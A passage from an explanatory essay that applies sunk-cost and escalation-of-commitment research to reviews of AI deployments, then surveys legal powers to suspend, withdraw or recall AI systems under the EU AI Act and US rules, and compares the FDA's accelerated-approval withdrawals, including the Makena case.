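The outside judges were less willing than the presidents to finish the plane, but most would still have done it. The gap between the two projects was 69 percentage points for presidents and 58 for outsiders. If these results carry over to AI systems, an independent reviewer who knows how much an operator has spent on a system will make much the same mistake as the person who approved it. The right-hand column suggests asking reviewers instead whether they would adopt the system today if the organisation had never bought it.

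However, part of the gap may have nothing to do with sunk costs. A final $1 million finishes a $10 million plane, whereas $1 million spent from scratch may buy only a poor one. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and ran another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million. Again 10 of 60 participants said yes. But the company that had not started would then have to pay ten times as much as the other, which is a good reason to refuse. Neither comparison isolates the effect of past spending. An AI system already in use has no final tenth left to build, so its operator may feel less drawn to complete the project than the students did.

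Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment with real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre paid the full $15, $2 less or $7 less, at random. The researchers dropped six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted the tickets that the others used:

| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
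| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

The full-price buyers used more tickets in the first half of the season, but the groups did not differ significantly in the second half. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first-half differences are significant only on one-tailed tests, which count a difference only if it goes in the predicted direction. They would miss the 5 per cent threshold on the more usual two-tailed test. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 one, which is odd if the amount people had paid influenced their attendance.

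A simpler explanation for one of their questionnaire results is that students may have taken a higher price as a sign of a better trip. The students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. In a later version, students imagined that they had won a free trip on the radio and had to pick one of the two. Of 86 students, 44 still chose the $100 trip, though they had spent nothing.

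*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 estimates from the broader literature, published between 1976 and 2013, and still found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Its size depended on whether people were deciding to use something they had already paid for or to put more money into an unfinished project. In decisions about use, the effect faded with time, as it did in the theatre study. The operator of an AI system faces both kinds of decision, since it must choose whether to keep using what it bought and whether to pay for the next round of retraining and support.

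Some of the studies that Roth and colleagues reviewed found no sunk cost effect. In a large field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues sold households a water purifier at different prices, and those who had paid more did not use it more. Most players in a computer treasure hunt run by Friedman and colleagues ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when they decided whether to keep digging there. The reviewed study closest to the case of an AI contract is an experiment by Vetter and colleagues, in which sunk costs made people more likely to stick with an earlier decision to outsource IT. According to *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, people were claiming that software projects are especially prone to the effect before anyone had compared its size in IT and other projects.

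Sunk cost is only one of several causes of escalation. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) used meta-analysis in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* to compare the many factors and theories that researchers had proposed over some 35 years. Roth and colleagues cite this work for the point about sunk cost.

### Whether persistence is a mistake

Waiting can be rational if useful information is on its way, so none of this shows that people who persist are wrong. Arkes and Blumer discuss a version of this objection by Northcraft and Wolf, who argued that people in many escalation experiments had good reason to go on. For example, someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because the bus is more likely to come soon.

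The students with the nearly finished plane may also have believed it would sell. On average they gave it a 41 per cent chance of financial success, against 34 per cent among those whose company had not started. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel tested whether this optimism was causing the effect by telling half of their participants the exact chance of success. Those participants still showed the sunk-cost effect, so the effect does not depend on inflated hopes.

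Arkes and Blumer also asked a question that gave no reason for optimism. A student has bought two identical frozen dinners, for $3 and $5, has heated both and can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one. New information could not make the $5 dinner any better, and the student has no reputation to protect. But the student also gives up nothing by choosing it, so the answers show only that past spending attracts some people, not that they would sacrifice anything for it.

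Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management of*, escalation, made persistence costly and stated the odds. They worked with 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. The employees read that their division had set aside $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 of it, but that the customer would probably buy from a competitor. They could stop there and lose $60,000. Or they could spend the other $40,000 for a 20 per cent chance of getting everything back, which meant an expected loss of:

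0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000

Of the 118 people who answered, 56 chose to continue. Some of them may have wanted to keep the customer, but on the stated figures continuing was the worse choice. This design is better than the airline story at answering the objection that continuing could be rational.

People may also stick with a decision to protect their reputation. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reported three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people and concluded that decision-makers who escalate their commitment to an earlier decision are both trusted and trustworthy. Someone playing a manager in an experiment may therefore persist because that is how a dependable manager behaves. Real managers may also worry about their jobs. *Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) followed nearly 1,500 corporate bankers from 1994 to 2014 and found that they were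 more likely to leave their bank after loans they had arranged ran into trouble.

Who should review a deployment depends on which of the two objections applies. If approvers persist because they know something useful about the system, replacing them loses that knowledge. But if they persist to protect their reputations, the case for another reviewer is as strong as if they were irrational, because they get the benefit while the organisation bears the losses.

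### Changing the decision-maker

Dunegan and colleagues also tested what happens when somebody else takes over. They told half of the employees to imagine that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the original decision had shown good judgement and others that it had shown poor judgement. The table shows how many chose to continue:

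| Verdict on the original decision | Participant authorised it | Predecessor authorised it |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Both groups together | 30 of 60 (50%) | 26 of 58 (45%) |

Replacing the decision-maker made little difference overall. Newcomers were more willing to stop than original decision-makers who had been praised, but less willing than those who had been criticised. The verdict, whether praise or criticism, had no significant effect on newcomers. Praise also made the remaining gamble seem less risky to people who had authorised the spending.

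The researchers advised firms to keep the original managers and present disappointing results in a harsh light, but one questionnaire is limited evidence for that advice. The wording of the options changed along with the verdict. Some participants could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while others had to "accept a loss" of $60,000, and this may account for part of the difference. The participants also had accurate figures, whereas managers in a real firm may hide the figures if they expect blame. Barry Staw and Jerry Ross, whose advice the experiment was testing, had warned that bad news gets filtered on its way up an organisation, and they wanted firms to reward honest reporting as much as success.

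Evidence from real banks gives better support for changing the decision-maker. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) studied 132 Californian banks over nine years. They looked at provisions (money set aside for expected loan losses) and write-offs (loans the bank accepts it has lost). Turnover among senior executives predicted both. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the idea that the banks were dismissing executives after admitting losses.

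The bank study is the strongest evidence here for giving the review to someone other than the approver, because the decisions were real and involved large sums. But the banks didn't get new executives at random. A new owner or a worried regulator could have caused both the change of management and the write-offs. New executives also have a motive to declare losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors, and a count of write-offs doesn't show whether they gave up on loans that would have recovered. The study therefore supports the view that newcomers are more willing to admit failure, but not that they judge it more accurately. A newcomer reviewing an AI system might likewise be too quick to end its use.

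The other evidence is harder to apply to organisations. Most of the experiments used students and imaginary money, and Roth and colleagues found that sunk costs affect young people and students particularly strongly, so these studies may overstate the effect on experienced officials. Training may not protect those officials, though. When Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, about a third chose the less enjoyable trip, about the same share as among psychology students. Participants in these role-plays also decided alone, whereas an AI deployment usually involves managers, lawyers and buyers, and the person who approved it may have only one vote. No participant in these experiments had to decide whether to keep an AI system running.

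### Changing how the decision is made

An organisation that cannot bring in a new reviewer may be able to change the conditions under which the original one decides. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of doing this and found three most effective: making a bad outcome less threatening, setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if missed, and judging decision-makers on how they decided rather than on the results.

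Later work casts doubt on some of this advice. In the engineering firm, gentler feedback made the people responsible more likely to continue. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the finding on judging people by their process, first with materials very close to the originals and then with a stronger version. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists the attempt as failed.

That replication concerned accountability, so the advice on minimum targets still rests on the 1992 result. That advice is also the easiest of the three to apply to AI systems. When a benefits agency approves a fraud model, for example, it can write down the lowest success rate at which it would keep using the model. The people setting the figure have not yet spent much money or defended the model in public, and later reviewers will find it harder to decide that a poor result is good enough.

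## What the law allows: powers to suspend, withdraw or recall a system

An organisation that sets its own minimum success rate for a system can lower that rate when the system misses it. A legal duty is harder to escape, because someone outside the organisation may be able to enforce it. AI laws differ in who may reopen a deployment decision, what that person must show first, and whether the result can be an order to switch the system off or only a demand for information.

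The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out unusually detailed powers to suspend, withdraw or recall AI systems. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include tools that rank job applicants or assess people for public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved many of its dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the Act with the changes marked.

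### From monitoring to recall

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A benefits agency that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still complies with the Act. Under Article 73, the provider must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities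 before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority.

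These duties leave the first judgement to the people with the most to lose if it is unfavourable. A provider may sincerely believe that a bad result is no reason to doubt the system, as many of the managers in the escalation experiments might have done. Incident reports partly remedy this, because a death or a flooded power station is harder to explain away than a falling success rate. But a benefits model that wrongly delays thousands of small payments may never cause an incident that anyone recognises as serious.

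Under the Act, withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. For software that runs in the cloud, Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* lists remote deactivation, patching, a return to an earlier version and limits on user access as possible forms of recall. Tartaro adapted this voluntary advice from an international standard on consumer products. He also recommends that organisations rehearse recalls and keep a record of every place where a system is running. The legal definition suits a product that one company sells to another better than a model that an agency built for itself, because the agency never supplied the model to anyone else. An authority could still demand other corrective action.

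The Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially. Before selling such a system, a provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, in most cases by checking its own work. Article 43 requires the provider to repeat this conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will use the modified version. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid reassessment by describing future updates in advance. The rule also does not apply when the conditions in which a system is used change but the system does not. If a recession changes who claims benefits, for example, an agency's fraud model may become much less accurate without being modified, and the agency would have to rely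 on monitoring to notice.

### Orders by national authorities

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety, can overrule a provider that does not act. Article 79 sets out the main procedure:

1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it finds a breach, it orders the operator to correct the system, withdraw it or recall it. The operator gets at most 15 working days.
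3. If the operator does not do enough, the authority itself restricts, prohibits, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the Act treats the measure as justified.
5. If another country or the Commission objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. If it upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system. If it rejects the measure, the first country must lift it.

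The last two time limits shrink to 30 and 60 days when the system violates one of the Act's bans. For AI in medical devices and some other regulated products, regulators instead follow the procedures of those industries, where those procedures offer equivalent protection.

Article 80 lets an authority challenge a provider that has wrongly classed its system as not high-risk. Article 82 lets the authority require an operator to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. This is the closest the Act comes to letting an outsider reconsider the deployment itself, but it applies only if there is a risk to people or to some other public interest. Neither article lets anyone stop an agency wasting money on a fraud model that is lawful and harmless but works no better than a simple rule.

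Authorities have good access to evidence. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if testing and documents have not settled the matter. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for technical tests. Article 85 lets anyone complain, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Even with convincing evidence, the complainant has no right under that article to a decision on whether the system should stay in use.

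### Exemptions for systems that came first

The procedure for national orders has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. But the requirements that an authority would most often want to enforce start later because the European Union postponed them. It said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that applying the rules on time would have raised costs without good reason.

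The table shows how the Act treats systems that are already on the market or in use when each rule begins to apply:

| Rule | Applies from | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No exemption |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Providers had until 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No exemption |
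| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |

The postponement also affects articles that appear to be in force. Monitoring and incident reporting fall outside the postponed part of the Act, but they cover high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply until the last two dates. The provider's duty to correct or recall a system is in the postponed part. Until December 2027, an authority using Article 79 will therefore mostly have to rely on the bans and the transparency rules.

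The exemption in the last two rows grandfathers older systems. Article 111 originally exempted high-risk systems that came into use before 2 August 2026. It now exempts those that come into use before the new dates, which are 16 months later for areas such as hiring and two years later for regulated products. High-risk systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone has changed them. The exemption has no fixed end date for a private employer's system.

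A recital, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the law, widens the exemption further. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company that sells a CV-screening tool to one employer in November 2027 could therefore sell the identical tool to a hundred more employers in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. The usual argument for grandfathering is that people should not lose something they already rely on. That argument does not apply to the later buyers, because they did not rely on the tool before the law changed.

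The exemption also discourages improvement. A company that redesigns an old system to make it fairer may have to make the whole product meet the new standard, while a rival that leaves its system alone does not. Companies and authorities may disagree about what counts as a significant change. The original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but that test depends on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, which an exempt system may never have had.

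There is a reasonable case for some exemption. Without one, providers might have had to withdraw useful systems because the standards they were supposed to meet were unfinished. A fixed end date, such as the one for public authorities, would have addressed that concern while still requiring providers to reassess their systems. Other laws still apply to exempt systems, so an exempt hiring tool can still break discrimination or data protection law.

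### Bans that reach running systems

The bans in Article 5 also apply to existing systems. The two that began on 2 December 2026 cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. They prohibit both selling and using a system for these purposes, so a deployer who bought a "nudification" app years earlier has to stop using it to make such images.

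General image generators are a harder case, since many could produce such pictures but few people buy them for that. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that capability alone does not break the rule. A provider is in breach if the material is the system's intended purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry's lawyers doubt that contract terms alone would count as adequate safeguards. A customer who makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator breaks no rule. A provider can keep a general-purpose tool on the market by adding safeguards, which amounts to continuing under conditions, but safeguards cannot make a tool built for nudification lawful.

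The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office, part of the Commission, enforce the bans. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. This may be quicker than pursuing each app's developer, because an app that disappears from the main stores loses most of its new users, although existing users can keep using it.

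### General-purpose models and the AI Office

National authorities are badly placed to police a model that thousands of other products use, so the Act gives this job to the Commission. The Commission can demand information from a provider, evaluate a model and, under Article 93, request measures. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) reproduces the list of these measures, which range from complying with the Act's ordinary duties to restricting a model's supply, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if it has first evaluated the model and found serious, substantiated concern. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall contains no such condition, though any request must be "necessary and appropriate".

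The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and says the powers apply from 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties. The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for the models inside them, so it is unclear what recalling a model means.

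The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. A chatbot that a company builds on its own model would normally fall into this group. For these systems, the Office has the powers of a national authority, including the power to order corrective action, and can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. If a national authority asks the Office to look into one of them, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. This improves on Article 85, which does not entitle a challenger to a reasoned answer.

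Article 75b, one of the new articles, deals expressly with reopening. If a company under investigation promises to change its behaviour, the Office can make the promise binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its promise, or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. This power applies only to the settlement between the company and the regulator. The company's own decision to launch the product stands unless the regulator finds a legal reason to revisit it.

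### American rules for agencies and developers

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but its government has set a rule for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. If an agency cannot bring a high-impact use up to this standard, it must stop using the AI for that purpose. The rule does not cover national security systems.

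The memorandum is tougher than the EU's approach in one respect, because it gives systems already in use a year to comply and no permanent exemption. It also reverses the usual burden, since an agency that does nothing is supposed to lose the use of the system.

However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The second ground favours systems that an agency has come to depend on. For example, a hospital service has a better case for a waiver if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work by hand. Agencies must track their waivers and report them to OMB, which at least leaves a record for a later reviewer.

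The memorandum's 2024 predecessor let agencies ask for more time, and their inventories for that year recorded extensions for about 200 uses that affected rights or safety. This suggests that agencies will use whatever flexibility they have, but it does not show evasion, because some may have needed a few months to finish good work. The inventories are also weak evidence of whether the rule ends bad deployments, since Tran's caution about cancellations applies equally to systems that agencies list as retired. Each agency also judges its own compliance, and a new administration can rewrite the rule, as happened in 2025.

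State laws on the developers of the most advanced models go less far. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not let the attorney general or the emergency services office order a model out of service. If a developer's own plan requires it to stop supplying a dangerous model, it could be penalized for failing to do so. But the developer wrote the plan and can revise it, as long as it publishes its reasons.

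New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped that ban when they agreed on the final version. Similarly, California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and would have let the attorney general seek a court order. The rules that survived in both states require developers to disclose information. Another authority may use that information to act under some other law, but these laws do not give it the power to act.

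### Finality, reliance and compensation

Legal systems also have reasons to leave old decisions alone. Permit holders hire staff and buy equipment because they expect their permits to last, and few people would invest if the state could cancel permits at will. Courts in many countries protect such "legitimate expectations" if the authority created them and the holder reasonably relied on them.

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act shows how this works in detail. Section 48 covers permissions that were unlawful from the beginning, and section 49 covers lawful ones. Where no more specific law applies, the rules for a permit look like this:

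| Situation | May the authority end the permit? | Compensation for the holder |
|---|---|---|
| The permit was unlawful when issued | Yes, for the future or the past | Yes, if the holder's reliance deserves protection |
| The permit was lawful, but reserved a right to revoke | Yes, for the future | No |
| The holder broke a condition of a lawful permit | Yes, for the future | No |
| New facts would have justified a refusal, and the public interest is in danger | Yes, for the future | Yes, if reliance deserves protection |
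| A new law would have justified a refusal, and the public interest is in danger | Only if the holder has not yet made use of the permit | Yes, if reliance deserves protection |
| Revocation would prevent or remove serious harm to the common good | Yes, for the future | Yes, if reliance deserves protection |

The authority normally has one year to act after it learns the relevant facts. An authority that waits too long to act on a critical audit may therefore lose the power to do so, and a good record of when officials learned something can count against them. Someone who got the permit by fraud, or by giving substantially wrong information, cannot claim protection.

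The rule on new laws, like the AI Act's exemption for existing systems, makes it safer for an operator to start early than to wait. This gives companies a reason to deploy before new rules take effect.

Having to pay compensation makes it more expensive for an authority to revoke a permit. Suppose a company spends €500,000 on equipment because it holds a lawful permit for an AI service, and expects to earn €900,000 in profit. New facts then show that the service is dangerous, and the authority revokes the permit. If the company can resell the equipment for €100,000, it has lost €400,000 by relying on the permit. It can claim roughly that amount, but not the lost profit. The €400,000 is a sunk cost for the company, but compensating the company is a switching cost for the authority, which rises with the amount the company has already spent.

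An authority can avoid most of this by planning for revocation when it grants the permit. If it reserves a right to revoke, or attaches a condition such as a maximum error rate, it may be able to end the permit later without paying. German law limits such clauses where the applicant has a legal right to the permit. Applicants may also invest less if the authority could revoke their permit, and some useful services will never start. That drawback is worth accepting when officials know little about how a system will perform, because they are then more likely to need to revoke the permit.

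These rules give many AI deployments only limited protection. The provider of a high-risk system usually certifies its own product under the AI Act, so it has no official permit to rely on. A public agency that wants to stop using a model it bought has to deal with its contract rather than revoke a permit, and the supplier's claim depends on what the contract says about ending early.

Finality matters more for the individual decisions that a system helped to make. The parallel rules for benefits in German social law generally require an agency to correct a wrongful refusal retroactively, within time limits. Recovering money paid by mistake is harder if the recipient relied on it in good faith. An agency that discovers a faulty scoring model may therefore have to repay the people it underpaid while leaving much of the overpaid money with its recipients. This is expensive, but otherwise claimants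 would pay for the agency's error.

### Orders so far

The Commission first used its new powers on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent formal questions about safety and security to developers, including some of the most advanced. It asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data. Such requests come before any formal finding of a breach.

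Two weeks later, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the Commission said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. A public threat can be useful even if the Commission never issues an order, because a provider may change its product to avoid one. Outsiders cannot easily tell when a provider has done this.

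None of these steps took a model off the market. The powers were only four months old in early December, so this is weak evidence of what the Commission would do in an emergency. The Commission's capacity is a more immediate concern. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Evaluating a single frontier model could occupy much of that team, and the provider will usually know far more about the model than the team does. The procedure was also not yet settled in the autumn, when the Future of Life Institute commented on a draft of the detailed rules for AI systems in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

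Older laws have produced more actual orders. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was the subject of an export-control order. Data protection authorities can even order a company to delete a model. *The Deployment of an AI System*, a training text on data protection, describes this as a last resort that no EU authority had yet used.

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system, the agency alleged, had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the models it had built from them. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the order could prevent it from starting again but came too late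 to protect the customers whom staff had followed around the shops.

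## Records from medicines, medical devices, aircraft and expiring laws

The AI Act's powers to suspend and recall systems are too new to show how regulators will use them, but other fields have longer records. American regulators have approved some drugs on incomplete evidence since 1992, and researchers have counted how often and how fast those approvals ended. Aviation authorities ground aircraft and later let them fly again, and some legislatures pass laws that expire unless renewed.

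### Selling a drug while its trial runs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a company to show that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. For serious diseases with few treatments, it can grant accelerated approval based only on an effect on an earlier measure, such as tumour size, that the FDA thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial. The drug can get full approval if the trial succeeds, but the FDA may withdraw the approval if it fails. Each approval covers one use, so a drug can lose its approval for breast cancer and stay on sale for other cancers.

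Early access to medicines can greatly benefit patients. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 cancer patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

In return for accelerated approval, a drug company agrees to finish a confirmatory trial by a certain date, and many companies miss it. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) covers 100 trials that companies had finished, or should have finished, by September 2021. The FDA had typically allowed three and a half years for a trial. Fifty-four were late, and 24 of those were still unfinished, typically 1.8 years after the deadline.

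The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported a lower figure in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of 104 approvals with unfinished trials, 35 had a trial past its original completion date, including four that were between five and nearly twelve years late. The 104 exclude approvals whose trials finished late and include many whose trials were not yet due, so the figure understates how often companies miss their deadlines. From 2018 to 2021, the two main public health insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials, so a company whose trial runs late keeps earning money from the drug.

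The best figures on withdrawal are for cancer drugs. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 uses granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, 31 had lost their approval and 34 were still pending. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years overall, 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of approval, and 7.3 years when it was not.

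Drugs that reached full approval show a similar gap. Those with a trial under way took a median of 2.8 years, against 5.6 years for the others (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*). Starting a trial early probably saves time, since a trial cannot produce results until it begins. But companies that start early may also have more money or a more promising drug, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

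Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal of a cancer approval fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024. If the periods refer to the date of approval, part of this fall occurs because the later average leaves out the slowest withdrawals, which haven't happened yet. For example, a 2020 approval can't yet have been withdrawn after nine years.

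Outside cancer, a failed trial has often led to no change in a drug's approval. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identified eight approved uses with a failed confirmatory trial between 1992 and 2018. Only one lost its approval because of the failure, more than 11 years after the FDA granted it. Three others justifiably got full approval because different trials succeeded.

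The FDA rarely has to force the withdrawal of an accelerated approval. According to *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* (2026), manufacturers requested 92 per cent of withdrawals, though Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that they did so mostly after the FDA had asked them to. Only three companies have contested a proposed withdrawal. Doctors may also react before the regulator does. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research in which use of cancer drugs with accelerated approval fell after a negative trial result.

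### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. That trial had not shown that the babies were healthier, so the approval letter required another trial to find out. The new trial, nearly four times as large, found no improvement in the babies' health and no reduction in premature births.

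| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena and requires the confirmatory trial |
| October 2019 | Researchers publish the failed trial, and the FDA's outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| 14 October 2020 | The manufacturer requests a hearing |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place |
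| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval of Makena and its generic versions |

The drug thus stayed on the market for almost three and a half years after its failure was public. Most of the delay was procedural. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing, and the two sides then spent over a year on document requests, the choice of advisers and the wording of the questions. Little of the delay came from disagreement about the trial's main result. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, records that the manufacturer, Covis, accepted that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, and the advisers at the hearing agreed by 15 votes to none. Thirteen of the 15 thought the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena worked.

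Covis argued that the failed trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and proposed keeping Makena on sale for a higher-risk group while it ran another study. It had picked out 87 higher-risk women from the failed trial after seeing the results. Such an analysis can suggest a new trial, but it is poor evidence of benefit, because anyone who tries enough subgroups will probably find one that did well by chance. Covis also said another trial would be easier to run if the drug stayed on sale. The patients' representative on the committee disagreed, saying that if she could get Makena from a doctor, she would do that rather than join a trial where she might be given a placebo. Another adviser worried that withdrawing the drug would discourage women from volunteering. The committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market while another study was done.

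Several advisers stressed that nobody had proved Makena useless, and one said that knowledge about the drug was back where it had been before any study. Makena still lost its approval, because the company had to show that it worked. FDA explains in *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* that without proof of effectiveness "no level of risk is justified". Operators of AI systems often do the opposite and keep a system until a critic proves that it fails.

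The drug centre that approved Makena also proposed withdrawing it, contrary to what one would expect from the research on escalation. The centre may have found this easier because it had specified the test in 2011, before it knew the result. It also did not make the final decision. The commissioner and the chief scientist did, after a hearing run by an official from a different FDA centre. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner when the FDA granted the hearing, had stepped aside from the case because she had worked on it before.

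### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), too late to apply to Makena. The law lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough*, 2025) and set targets for enrolment and completion. Companies must now report progress about every 180 days instead of every year. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that failure to run the trial with due diligence can be grounds for a fast withdrawal. The FDA therefore no longer has to wait for a trial result, which a slow company may never produce, before it acts to withdraw a drug.

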